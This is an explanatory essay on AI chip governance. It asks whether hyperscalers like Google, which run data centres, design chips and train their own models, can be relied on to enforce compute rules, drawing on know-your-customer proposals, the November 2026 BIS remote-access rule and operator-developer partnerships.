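# Whether AI chip governance must constrain the cloud operator itself

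## Cloud operators, their chips and two ways to govern them

AI chip governance is the attempt to oversee AI development through the specialised chips it runs on. Chips are suited to this because officials can count them, locate them and restrict their sale, which is much harder with software or ideas. Most of these chips are in large data centres. The company that runs a data centre and controls its machines is the *operator*, whether it rents the machines out or uses them itself. A very large operator, such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon or Meta, is a *hyperscaler*.

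Proposals for governing the chips take two broad forms. Some make the operator legally responsible for knowing who uses its machines and for refusing forbidden work. Others build a function into the chip that measures or limits what the chip does. How far a regulator can rely on the operator depends on what else the company does, and the largest operators have several roles.

### What the chips do and who handles them

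An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor specialised for doing huge numbers of simple arithmetic operations in parallel. Training and running an AI model consists largely of such operations. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium are the leading examples in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. A *FLOP* is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. Researchers measure the size of a training run in total FLOP and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second.

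A hundred chips are far too few for the largest training runs, as a rough calculation shows. The Nvidia H100, released in 2022, can perform at most about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second at the 16-bit precision common in training, and a real training run achieves perhaps 40% of that. At that rate, a single H100 would take nearly 8,000 years to complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the size above which a 2023 US executive order required developers to report to the government. Thirty thousand H100s would take a little over three months. The chips would also have to exchange intermediate results constantly, so developers usually put them close together and connect them with very fast links. Frontier projects, which aim at the most capable models, need tens to hundreds of thousands of chips, according to Epoch AI, which puts the H100's price at release at $34,000 and the power draw of a current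 chip at around 1,000 watts. At that price, a hundred thousand H100s cost $3.4 billion, not including the building. Few companies can spend that much, so many AI developers rent chips instead.

An *H100-equivalent* is a unit of computing capacity ("compute") equal to one H100 chip. To convert other chips to this unit, Epoch AI divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. A million of Google's seventh-generation TPUs, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, therefore count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. US export rules use *total processing performance* (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The H100's TPP is about 16,000.

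Several companies handle an AI chip before it trains anything. The designer creates the circuits and usually writes the firmware, the low-level software that starts the chip and controls its basic functions. Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei all design AI chips. Huawei relies on a separate manufacturing chain, while the other four send their designs to one manufacturer, the Taiwanese company TSMC. Another company can be involved between design and manufacture. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the US chip company Broadcom as the producer of Google's TPUs. Server makers often assemble the finished chips into machines, which the operator then installs.

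A *tenant* rents computing power from the operator and controls only its own software. The operator keeps control of the building, the network and the power supply. It also collects *telemetry*, routine readings from each chip such as power, temperature and utilisation. The regulator, which is outside this chain, writes and enforces the rules. It is one kind of *verifier*, a party that wants assurance about how someone uses chips. Another state can also be a verifier, for instance under a treaty.

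### One company in several roles

Google does nearly everything on that list except fabricate the chips and regulate them. It designs the TPU and runs the data centres that house it. Its cloud division rents machines to tenants, and its laboratory Google DeepMind trains the Gemini models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that, according to Google, about half of the company's machine-learning compute goes to the cloud division. DeepMind shares the other half with internal uses such as recommender systems. The cloud half includes the compute Google uses to run Gemini for business customers, so the split does not cleanly separate tenants' work from Google's own.

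OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents (90% interval 1.3 to 2.2 million), Anthropic about 1.2 million (0.8 to 1.7 million), and Google DeepMind, which runs on its parent company's machines, about 1.6 million (1.0 to 2.5 million). A laboratory inside a cloud operator can therefore use as much compute as the largest outside customers, and a rule that applied only to outside customers would not cover it.

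Companies also move between roles. Meta runs its own data centres and has no cloud division, but since late 2025 it has signed large deals to rent capacity from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. SpaceX, which took over the AI developer xAI, now rents out part of the capacity xAI had built for its own models to customers including Anthropic and Google. OpenAI has become a chip designer, and Broadcom has started shipping the first chips OpenAI designed, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*.

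An *in-house accelerator* is an AI chip that an operator designs for its own data centres. Google's TPU fitted that description for years, when outsiders could rent one but not buy one. That has begun to change. In September 2026, Broadcom's chief executive spoke to analysts about speeding up deliveries of the Ironwood TPU to Anthropic as well as to Google, according to SiliconANGLE. Most hyperscalers now have programmes to design their own AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) lists Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft alongside OpenAI, and gives a forecast that servers with custom chips will make up 27.8% of AI server shipments in 2026. Oracle, the exception among the large operators, buys from Nvidia and AMD and has chosen not to develop an accelerator, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom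 AI Silicon Strategies*.

### Who owns the compute

Epoch AI estimates that five US hyperscalers (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Google owns the most, with around 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (April 2026). TPUs account for almost 4 million of these, with an interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million. Nvidia chips make up most of the compute at each of the other four.

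| Operator | AI compute owned, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Of which in-house accelerators | Rents to tenants | Own lab for large models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million | almost 4 million (3.1–4.5 million) | yes | yes |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | few; not in the estimate | yes | yes |
| Amazon | roughly 2.5 million | less than half; probably 0.5 million or more | yes | yes |
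| Meta | about 2.3 million | few; not in the estimate | no | yes |
| Oracle | just over 1 million | none | yes | none listed |

The totals for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle come from press reports of Epoch AI's data. The five companies' totals add up to a little over 14 million, or about 71% of a world stock of some 20 million, which is consistent with the headline share. The lower bound for Amazon's own chips is based on a single site, the Project Rainier campus in Indiana, where Anthropic is the tenant. Epoch AI estimates that the site has about 500,000 H100-equivalents of Trainium2 chips. The dataset leaves out Microsoft's and Meta's custom chips, so there is no figure for either company's own chips. Epoch AI says only that the two companies produce far fewer than Google and Amazon do.

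All of these figures are estimates from a simulation. Chip vendors rarely disclose who bought what, so Epoch AI combines company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports, then gives the median result with an interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile. It assigns ownership informally to the company that appears to control the machines, even where outside investors hold a share, which suits a discussion of operators better than a strict legal test would. The count also includes chips that aren't running yet, because it generally records a chip when the vendor books the sale, which can be months before the chip is used. Epoch AI estimates that perhaps 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025.

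The ownership estimates stop there, and the stock has grown quickly since. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* calculates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in its third fiscal quarter of 2026. That was 2 million H100-equivalents, double the previous quarter and about half of Google's TPU stock at the end of 2025. Some of those chips may have gone to Anthropic, so the shipments can't simply be added to Google's total.

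### Duties on the operator, functions in the chip

An *operator-level obligation* is a legal duty on the operator to identify, record, report or refuse certain uses of its machines. A simple example is customer identification, which banks call "know your customer". Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, was meant to make US cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report when one of them trained a highly capable model. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) builds on that order with a larger scheme in which operators would secure their infrastructure, keep records, verify what customers do and enforce the rules. Such duties are carried out by the company's staff and systems, so the regulator depends on what the operator finds out and passes on.

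A *chip-level mechanism* is a function in the chip or its firmware that measures, proves or limits what the chip does. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, uses the term "hardware-enabled mechanisms" for much the same thing in *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024). One of its examples is the offline licence, which covers a limited amount of work. Once the licence is used up, the chip slows down or stops until someone supplies a new one. CNAS was thinking chiefly of exported and smuggled chips, where the concern is a foreign buyer whom the US government cannot inspect. A domestic hyperscaler raises different concerns, if any, but the licence would meter its chips in the same way.

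Many chip-level mechanisms depend on *attestation*, a cryptographically signed statement by a device about its identity or the software it runs. The usual procedure is short:

1. During manufacture, the chip receives a secret key that should never leave it. The designer vouches for the matching public key, which anyone can use to check the chip's signatures.
2. When the chip starts, a small protected component computes a fingerprint of the firmware as it loads. Changing even one character of the firmware would change the fingerprint.
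3. A verifier sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs that number together with the fingerprint and returns the result.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the public key and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved firmware. The random number rules out a recording of an older, honest reply.

The protected component and its secret key form the *root of trust*, on which every attestation from the device depends. Anyone who copies the key, or builds the component to misreport the fingerprint, can sign false statements that look exactly like true ones. A valid signature is therefore good evidence only if the verifier trusts whoever made the root of trust and anyone who has since had the chance to tamper with it.

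Google already uses a technique of this kind to check remotely that the chips in its data centres remain uncompromised, as CNAS notes. Google is both the operator and the verifier, which is sensible for a company guarding its own machines against intruders. A regulator who wanted assurance about Google itself would need to know who else could check the signature and who made the keys.

### Three roles an operator can have in a rule

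A law might ban unlicensed training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and require every cloud operator to refuse them. The operator could then be fined for ignoring this duty. To comply, it would have to check who its tenants are and how much compute each of them uses. If the operator wanted to carry out such a run itself, someone would have to check whether it had a licence and kept to it.

A company under a duty can also check others or be checked, and ordinary regulated companies live with such duties. It is harder for a company to both check others and be checked, and how much it would do both depends on its business. Oracle would mostly check others, since it mainly rents out its AI chips. Meta has no cloud customers to check, so the law would apply to it almost entirely as a company that trains its own models. Google, Microsoft and Amazon would have all three roles, and some of the customers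 they checked would compete with their own laboratories. Google also designed most of the chips that make up its compute.

Heim and colleagues recognized part of the difficulty. They define compute providers to include companies that use their machines mainly for themselves, and they insist that an AI company should not escape the rules by classing its work as internal or by failing to name itself as a customer. In-house training would therefore fall under the same rules as rented work. This settles who has the duty but leaves open who checks that the operator has met it. If the operator's own compliance department does, the operator is checking itself. The question is whether a rule may give the job of checking others to a company that itself needs to be checked.

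## The case for relying on the operator as enforcer

A government that wants to know who is training large AI models could require developers to report it. Heim and colleagues doubt this would be enough, because developers have growing incentives to obscure what they do and governments lack practical ways to check. Their scheme therefore gives duties to the cloud operator as well. Governments use private companies as go-betweens in other fields too. Airlines must verify passengers' identities and refuse to carry some of them, and in some countries telephone and internet companies must store records of customers' activity for a fixed time.

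### What the argument assumes

The proposal works best if there are few operators to supervise, and the cost of frontier-scale data centres has kept the number small. Each large operator serves several AI developers, so supervising one operator gives a regulator some view of their work. The operator can also sort its customers by the amount of compute they use. Most use far less compute than a frontier training run requires, and the regulator can leave them alone.

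Operators also already collect much of the necessary data, mainly to bill their customers. The simplest estimate of a customer's compute multiplies the combined peak speed of the customer's chips by the rental time and an assumed utilisation rate. For example, a tenant that rents 10,000 H100s for thirty days could perform about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, assuming 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second per chip and 40% utilisation. That is a tenth of the reporting threshold in the 2023 executive order. Billing data can only show what the tenant could have done, since the chips may have stood idle or worked on many small jobs. For a closer estimate, the operator can use telemetry, such as counts of the instructions each chip has executed and measurements of the data passing between machines.

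Heim and colleagues want operators to monitor how fast a customer computes as well as the total. A developer could train a model for a few weeks with one operator, then move the half-trained model to another. Neither operator would see the total cross the threshold, but each would see a customer computing at the pace of a frontier run. Operators could catch more of these cases if they shared some information with one another.

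An operator can also reduce or end a tenant's access to computing power at any moment. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) contrasts this with controls on chip exports. Once a chip has left the country, the exporting government can't call it back or decide how the buyer uses it. Rules for rented compute can therefore be more precise. A government could allow a foreign company to rent a few hundred chips but not ten thousand.

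The argument also assumes that the operator's interests differ from the developer's. A company that only rents out chips earns the same hourly rate whether or not the tenant has a licence for its training run, and it has no stake in the resulting model. If the company could be fined for hiding an unlicensed run, reporting it is safer. But the company also has a reason not to report a large customer, because a tenant who spends hundreds of millions of dollars can move to a less strict competitor. Heim and colleagues see the same danger between countries, so they regard international agreement as essential.

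Part of this case still holds when the operator trains its own models. The operator still has the usage data and can still switch off the machines, but it has no interest separate from the developer's.

### Four jobs for the operator

Heim and colleagues divide the operator's work into four "governance capacities". As a *securer*, the operator protects its buildings, networks and firmware so that intruders can't steal a trained model or disrupt a service that many people depend on. In 2024 they thought existing protection was probably enough against opportunistic attackers, provided customers also secured their own systems, but they did not think it would stop well-resourced and persistent ones.

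As a *record keeper*, the operator stores organised information about its customers and how they use the machines. Governments could use aggregated records to follow trends in AI development. After an accident, investigators could use detailed records to find out who had trained and run the system at fault. Heim and colleagues rate this as highly feasible because operators do much of it for their own purposes.

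A *verifier* compares what a customer has declared with data from the machines. If a developer reported ten small training runs, each below the threshold, the operator could look at which machines exchanged data and get a good idea of whether the chips had worked as ten separate groups or one large one. Operators can probably also distinguish large-scale training from inference (running a finished model). But they can't confirm which data a developer used, or whether it carried out a required safety test, without seeing the customer's code and data. Operators normally promise not to look at these without permission, unless the law compels them or they need to keep the machines working.

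*Confidential computing* may eventually offer a way round this. It runs code in a protected area of a processor, where even the operator can't read it. A customer could use it to prove one fact about a training run and keep the rest secret, but Heim and colleagues reported that nobody had fully validated such proofs in commercial use. They also expected new algorithms to change the patterns by which operators recognise training, and some customers to disguise their work.

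The *enforcer* refuses, slows or suspends a customer's access. Operators can easily do this to a whole account. Blocking one forbidden model while the customer's other work continues is harder, because the operator would again have to see code or data. Heim and colleagues keep enforcement separate from verification. Police or intelligence agencies might supply the reason for cutting off a customer. If the operator found a violation, a regulator might impose a fine and leave the customer's access in place.

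In many cases, Heim and colleagues would have the operator keep its records and release them to the government only when a law or a warrant required it. For large training runs, a regulator might require reports in advance. They also suggest that operators could report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This would protect customers' trade secrets and spare officials excessive data, but it would leave the operator to judge what is suspicious. A regulator who received no reports couldn't tell whether nothing suspicious had happened or the operator had been careless.

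### Knowing the customer, as banks do

Egan and Heim had already worked out the identification part of this scheme. Their starting point was a gap in US export controls. The controls restricted the sale of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips through the cloud, and US operators had no obligation to verify who their customers were. Egan and Heim advised against a blanket ban on such rentals, which they thought would cost US companies market share and push Chinese developers towards suppliers beyond US oversight. They proposed a know-your-customer scheme with four parts:

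1. The government sets a threshold in total operations and revises it as training becomes more efficient. Operators can apply it easily, because they bill in chip-hours, which convert into operations.
2. Operators above the threshold identify their customers, look for fraud, keep records and report any customer that fits a high-risk profile specified by the government.
3. The Department of Commerce builds up the staff and expertise to design the scheme with industry and then enforce it.
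4. The United States persuades other countries to adopt compatible rules, so that customers can't escape by renting elsewhere.

Microsoft had already proposed a scheme of this kind. Support from a large operator suggests that the duties are manageable, but it is weaker evidence that they would restrain Microsoft itself, since the scheme mainly targets customers.

Relying on the operator as enforcer follows a model from banking, where banks must identify their clients, keep records, and report or refuse suspicious transactions. Like a bank, an operator routinely sees its clients' activity and can ask them to explain something odd. There are also far fewer operators capable of hosting frontier training than there are banks, which should make supervision easier. Banks have sometimes failed in this role, so the comparison does not prove that the method works.

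A compute scheme modelled on banking can also leave out half of how banks are regulated. Know-your-customer duties concern other people's money, while a separate body of *prudential regulation* governs the bank's own conduct through requirements on matters such as licensing, capital and inspection. A bank can't satisfy its supervisors about its own risks by showing that it has identified all its clients. Egan and Heim mostly focus on the customer-facing half. On compute that large technology companies use internally, they say only that having those companies monitor themselves and keep records too could be desirable, and that the matter needs further research.

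### Who would check the operator

Heim and colleagues briefly discuss regulating the operators themselves. They describe operators as both intermediaries and agents, because operators pass on computing power but also set prices and choose their customers. The 2023 executive order required owners of clusters above 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second (about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision) to declare each cluster's location and total capacity. Heim and colleagues would add spot checks and a registry of chip sales and transfers. If the registry showed that an operator had received 150,000 chips but the operator had declared only 100,000, officials would know to ask about the other 50,000.

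They expect such checks to be needed much more once operators screen AI developers. Governments might then license operators, as they do companies that run critical infrastructure such as water supply. Officials would need more staff for inspections and investigations.

Heim and colleagues are most worried about operators that also develop AI, such as Google, or that have close financial ties to a developer, as Microsoft has with OpenAI and Amazon with Anthropic. They see "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" in these cases, because both sides profit from rapid progress. They call for extra reporting and outside scrutiny, and suggest a scheme to protect and encourage whistleblowers. They think prudential regulation may be necessary in the longer term. An operator that broke the rules could lose its operating licence or its supply of advanced chips. They also consider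 using antitrust law to limit the partnerships that create the strongest incentives to collude.

The best-known case for relying on operators already includes a warning about the largest of them. But Heim and colleagues give the subject three paragraphs in a paper of about forty pages and do not work out any of the remedies in detail. Some of the remedies also suit a partnership better than a single company. A rule requiring independence between operator and customer could separate Amazon's compliance staff from Anthropic, but Google's compliance staff and Google DeepMind would still have the same owner.

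### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

The United States has now put part of the know-your-customer idea into force for export control. The agency responsible, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), concluded in 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its regulations. It repeated that view in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Egan and Heim had described this gap.

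The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the text, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI in general. The rule adds a section, § 744.24, to the export regulations. A company must obtain a licence when three conditions hold:

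1. It exports an advanced AI chip or related equipment, re-exports it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country.
2. It has "knowledge" that the equipment will go into a data centre that provides computing power to or for companies from certain places. These are companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China.
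3. The computing power provided exceeds 12,000,000 TPP in total.

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so roughly 760 H100s would reach the threshold, as would about 330 of Google's seventh-generation TPUs. The H100s would have cost about $26 million at their release price. At 40% utilisation, they would need more than ten years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, so the rule applies to far smaller customers than the 2023 executive order's training threshold did. The rule is also simple to apply, because an operator can calculate the TPP of the rented chips when it signs the contract.

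The limit covers linked data centres as well as single ones. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes linked data centres as facilities whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Without this provision, an operator could rent a Chinese customer 500 H100s at each of ten sites and stay below the threshold at every one. The firm advises companies with several sites to consider separating the compute that serves such customers from the rest.

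The "knowledge" standard in US export regulations determines how closely a company must check its customers. Knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness if someone consciously disregards known facts or deliberately avoids finding out. A supplier therefore can't protect itself by not asking. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on indirect ownership.

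The duty continues after the sale. If a foreign data centre buys chips for permitted work and later starts renting a large amount of computing power to a Chinese company, its owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, must then obtain a licence. Data centres that were already providing such a service have 90 days from the rule's effective date, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, are exempt. To rely on this exemption, an operator has to know something about what the tenant's software does, which is harder to establish than where the tenant is headquartered.

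Under § 744.24, officials depend heavily on the operator. They review licence applications case by case, but an application reaches them only if someone has identified the customer and added up the chips. An operator that misses a hidden owner, or deliberately overlooks one, will not apply for a licence. This is true of overseas data centres whether their operator is foreign or American.

A separate provision of the same rule treats foreign and American companies differently. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. The requirement applies regardless of who the data centre's tenants are, but it exempts reported shipments for companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in the United States. Morrison Foerster specifies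 that the exporter, re-exporter or company making the transfer must file the report.

A Malaysian cloud company that wants Nvidia chips for a site near Kuala Lumpur has to wait for officials to review a licence application. Microsoft could receive the same chips at a neighbouring site without that review. If Google shipped its own TPUs to its data centre in Singapore, it could be both the exporter and the recipient, so it would be reporting on itself.

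Other export rules also depend on where a company is headquartered. *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items* summarises guidance under which a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China needs a licence for advanced chips even at a site outside China. BIS says this requirement dates from November 2023. BIS uses a company's nationality as a rough guide to whether its statements need checking.

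### Independent tests and location checks

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) allows less reliance on companies' statements for exports to China and Macau of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200, which has more memory than the H100 but much the same TPP. Officials previously denied licences for these exports by default. They now consider each application on its merits if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, and if the exporter meets a list of conditions. One condition caps shipments to China and Macau at half the number of the same product shipped to customers in the United States.

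Another condition is that an independent laboratory test the chips before each shipment leaves the country. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there, and have no financial interest in any party to the sale. It picks a representative sample from each batch and checks that the chips' speed, memory and connections match the exporter's description. The agency says that laboratories without ties to manufacturers give unbiased results, unlike in-house testing. That reasoning would apply equally to an operator whose own staff certify that its training runs are within the law.

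A laboratory can establish from a sample how fast a chip is, but its work ends when the chips are shipped. To cover what happens afterwards, the exporter must certify that the Chinese recipient will screen its remote users and keep out unauthorised ones, and the application must list remote users from China and seven other places. BIS says it will routinely check the accuracy of relevant parts of these certifications by whatever methods it considers appropriate. To find out who is using a chip a year after shipment, officials would need either access to a data centre in China or the cooperation of the company that runs it.

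Nvidia has introduced checks of its own. On 30 November 2026 it announced that *neoclouds* (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States must use Fleet Intelligence, a free software tool that helps detect smuggled or diverted chips (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Earlier, Nvidia reportedly required cloud companies in Southeast Asia to join a monitoring programme to become official partners (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). Nvidia will also send inspectors to sites, according to Udinmwen (2026, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*).

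EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool estimates a chip's position from telemetry and communication delays, and that it covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is a small number compared with the world stock of about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) also cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that such methods are accurate to about 20 miles at best. This is enough to detect that a chip sold to Malaysia is in China, but it can't show whether a chip that has stayed in Malaysia is being used by a Chinese tenant, which is the subject of § 744.24. For that, Nvidia and the US government still depend on what the operator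 knows about its customers.

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would make location checks a legal requirement. As introduced, the bill would require advanced chips to have a means of verifying their location before anyone could export them, re-export them or transfer them within a foreign country. Exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been moved, diverted to another user or tampered with. The bill would cover other American designers' chips as well as Nvidia's, but only if they went abroad. It would not cover a TPU that Google installed in Iowa or the training run that Google carried out on it.

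| Measure | Whose claims someone else checks | What remains unchecked or rests on the operator's word |
|---|---|---|
| § 744.24, in force since November 2026 | Operators and suppliers that apply for a licence | Who an overseas operator's tenants are and how much they use |
| Licences for five countries, in force since November 2026 | Non-US companies, before shipment | US-headquartered companies' use of the chips, subject to reports on shipments |
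| H200-class exports to China, in force since January 2026 | The exporter, through a laboratory test | The Chinese operator's screening of remote users, subject to BIS checks |
| Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence requirement, announced November 2026 | Non-US neoclouds, on location | US operators, and what any operator uses its chips for |
| Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025 | Holders of exported chips, on location | Chips in the United States, and what anyone uses exported chips for |

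### Reasons for checking foreign operators more closely

None of these measures checks what a US operator does with its own chips at home. There are respectable reasons for this, beginning with jurisdiction. A US court can order Google to hand over records, and investigators can question its employees or search a data centre with a warrant. Egan and Heim see an advantage in most cloud companies being American and therefore subject to US rules. In Malaysia, US investigators need the Malaysian government's help. The US government compensates by acting before chips leave the country and by pressuring the host country. In the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and tougher licensing. Nvidia can also make its software a condition of doing business, which gives it access that US officials have no legal power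 to demand.

However, jurisdiction helps only if the company has a duty to enforce. Heim and colleagues point out that the emergency powers behind the 2023 order's rules for cloud customers cover transactions with foreigners. For reports from domestic companies, the order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government request information but does not set up continuous verification. They concluded that domestic oversight would probably need new legislation. Export controls were never meant to regulate how an American company trains a model in America. The lighter treatment of US operators therefore reflects the purpose of the law, not a finding that they are reliable.

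Penalties are another reason to trust companies within reach of US courts. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, officials can impose civil fines of up to twice the value of a transaction, and wilful violators can go to prison for up to twenty years. For a shipment just above the § 744.24 threshold, the fine could reach about $52 million. A hyperscaler could easily pay that, but the prosecution of an executive or the loss of export privileges would do it much more harm.

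Foreign neoclouds also have a lot to lose. They may have few assets in the United States, but they need a steady supply of new chips, which the US government can cut off. The bigger difference is the chance of getting caught, which depends on whether investigators can see the records.

A company's reputation gives it a further reason to comply. Banks, hospitals and governments entrust hyperscalers with sensitive data, and a proven false report to a regulator could damage that business for years. A small, new cloud company has less to protect and can reopen under another name. But customers also value discretion. Heim and colleagues note that fear of government access to data could make operators in countries with oversight less competitive. An operator might lose some customers by reporting too much, and false reports hurt its reputation only if someone discovers them.

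The best argument for trusting large US operators may be the paper trail that their business creates. Most are listed companies whose accounts outside auditors examine every year, and many also pass regular security audits in order to serve government customers. When an operator rents out ten thousand chips, both it and the customer record the transaction. To hide the work, the operator would have to falsify its own records, and an investigator who suspected a false report could compare them with the customer's. This check is not available when the operator trains its own model, because it holds the only set of records.

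## When the operator trains models for itself

The 2023 executive order required developers to report on their large models, including whether they had trained them on biological sequence data and how the models performed in safety tests. It named no method for checking these reports, and Heim and colleagues hoped to use the cloud operator's records to do so. When Google trains a model on its own machines, it is both the developer and the cloud operator, so its reports would be checked against its own records.

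### What is left of the operator's duties

An identity check is meant to find out who is behind an account, such as a shell company with a sanctioned parent. Google already knows who Google DeepMind is, so the regulator would learn nothing even if Google carried out the check perfectly.

Billing records also become much less useful. A company may charge its research division for compute, but consolidated accounts leave out transactions within the same group. Managers under the same chief executive keep the records for both the seller and the buyer. If they recorded a training run as work on search rankings, no outside customer would have books that showed otherwise.

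Refusing an unlicensed training run also costs the operator much more when the run is its own. Suppose the run needs 30,000 H100s for three months, and each chip rents for $2 an hour. If the operator turned away a tenant, it would give up about $130 million in rent, most of which it could recover by renting the chips to someone else. If it stopped its own run, it would also get the chips back, but it would lose the model and several months of work. For a company whose products depend on having a good model, that loss could be far greater than the rent.

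Large companies do sometimes restrain themselves. Compliance departments block projects, internal auditors report to the board, and the threat of prosecution applies to in-house work as much as to customers' work on rented chips. But this restraint depends on the chief executive siding with the compliance staff, perhaps while a rival is ahead. Heim and colleagues note that many industries restrict what the owner of a platform may do on it, and suggest a similar approach to prevent unfair practices in cloud computing. For Google, a strict version would mean separating the data centres from DeepMind, which is more drastic than a reporting problem calls for.

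### Google and Gemini

Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes training on the company's own TPU v5p chips, in groups of 8,960 called pods, across several data centres. A v5p's peak speed at 16-bit precision is a little under half the H100's. At 40% utilisation, one pod would need almost two years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and eight pods about three months. Eight pods are equivalent to about 33,000 H100s, less than 1% of the TPU capacity that Epoch AI estimates Google owned at the end of 2025.

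A run of that size would be hard to see in company-wide totals. Broadcom knows how many TPUs it has delivered, and an electricity supplier knows how much power a site draws, but neither knows what the chips are computing. If the law required a licence for the run, Google employees would have to discover the run, establish that it was unlicensed, report it and shut it down. A signed statement from the chips would not solve the problem by itself, because Google also designs the TPU.

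Google has little reason to hide a training run for Gemini, because it will sell access to the model. Customers and competitors can then test it, and outside researchers can estimate its training compute from its performance and published details. The risk of concealment is greater for a model that Google doesn't intend to release.

### Operators that invest in their tenants

Amazon and Anthropic are separate companies, so their dealings do produce invoices. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission, examines how closely such companies can be tied. It covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic. By January 2025, according to public reports, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google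 $2.55 billion.

The operators received significant equity and some rights to a share of the developers' revenue. Some agreements also gave them exclusive or preferential treatment, and potential influence through board seats or consultation rights. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on the operator's cloud services, which the FTC staff call "circular spending". The developers also got discounted compute, and the partners planned to develop chips together. The terms varied between partnerships, and the staff anonymised some details to protect trade secrets.

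These ties increase what an operator could lose by enforcing a rule. If Amazon had to halt an Anthropic training run and the news cut the value of an $8 billion stake by a tenth, Amazon would lose $800 million, about six times the rent in the example above. Heim and colleagues warn about collusion because of this shared interest.

The operator may also have a reason to be too strict. The FTC staff found that the partnerships gave operators access to sensitive information about the developers' models, methods, customers and finances, which the operators could use to build competing products. A duty to report suspicious training would give an operator with its own AI laboratory a respectable pretext for delaying a rival. Google both invests in Anthropic and competes with it, so a regulator could not easily predict whether Google would be too strict or too lenient with it.

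A partnership still leaves better evidence than in-house training does. Anthropic keeps its own records, and a false report would need the cooperation of people in two companies, any of whom might later talk. A government can also learn more if it has the power to demand answers. For its study, the FTC sent compulsory orders to five companies and obtained information that press reports and company announcements had left out. But it sent the orders in January 2024, received information until that September and published its report a year after the study began. A developer could have completed several three-month training runs in that time. The study was about competition, so it offers evidence of a motive for false reporting but not of any false report.

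### Operators that only collect rent

Among the five large US operators, Oracle comes closest to having no stake in what its tenants build. It has no model of its own to protect, so the argument for relying on the operator as an enforcer applies well to it.

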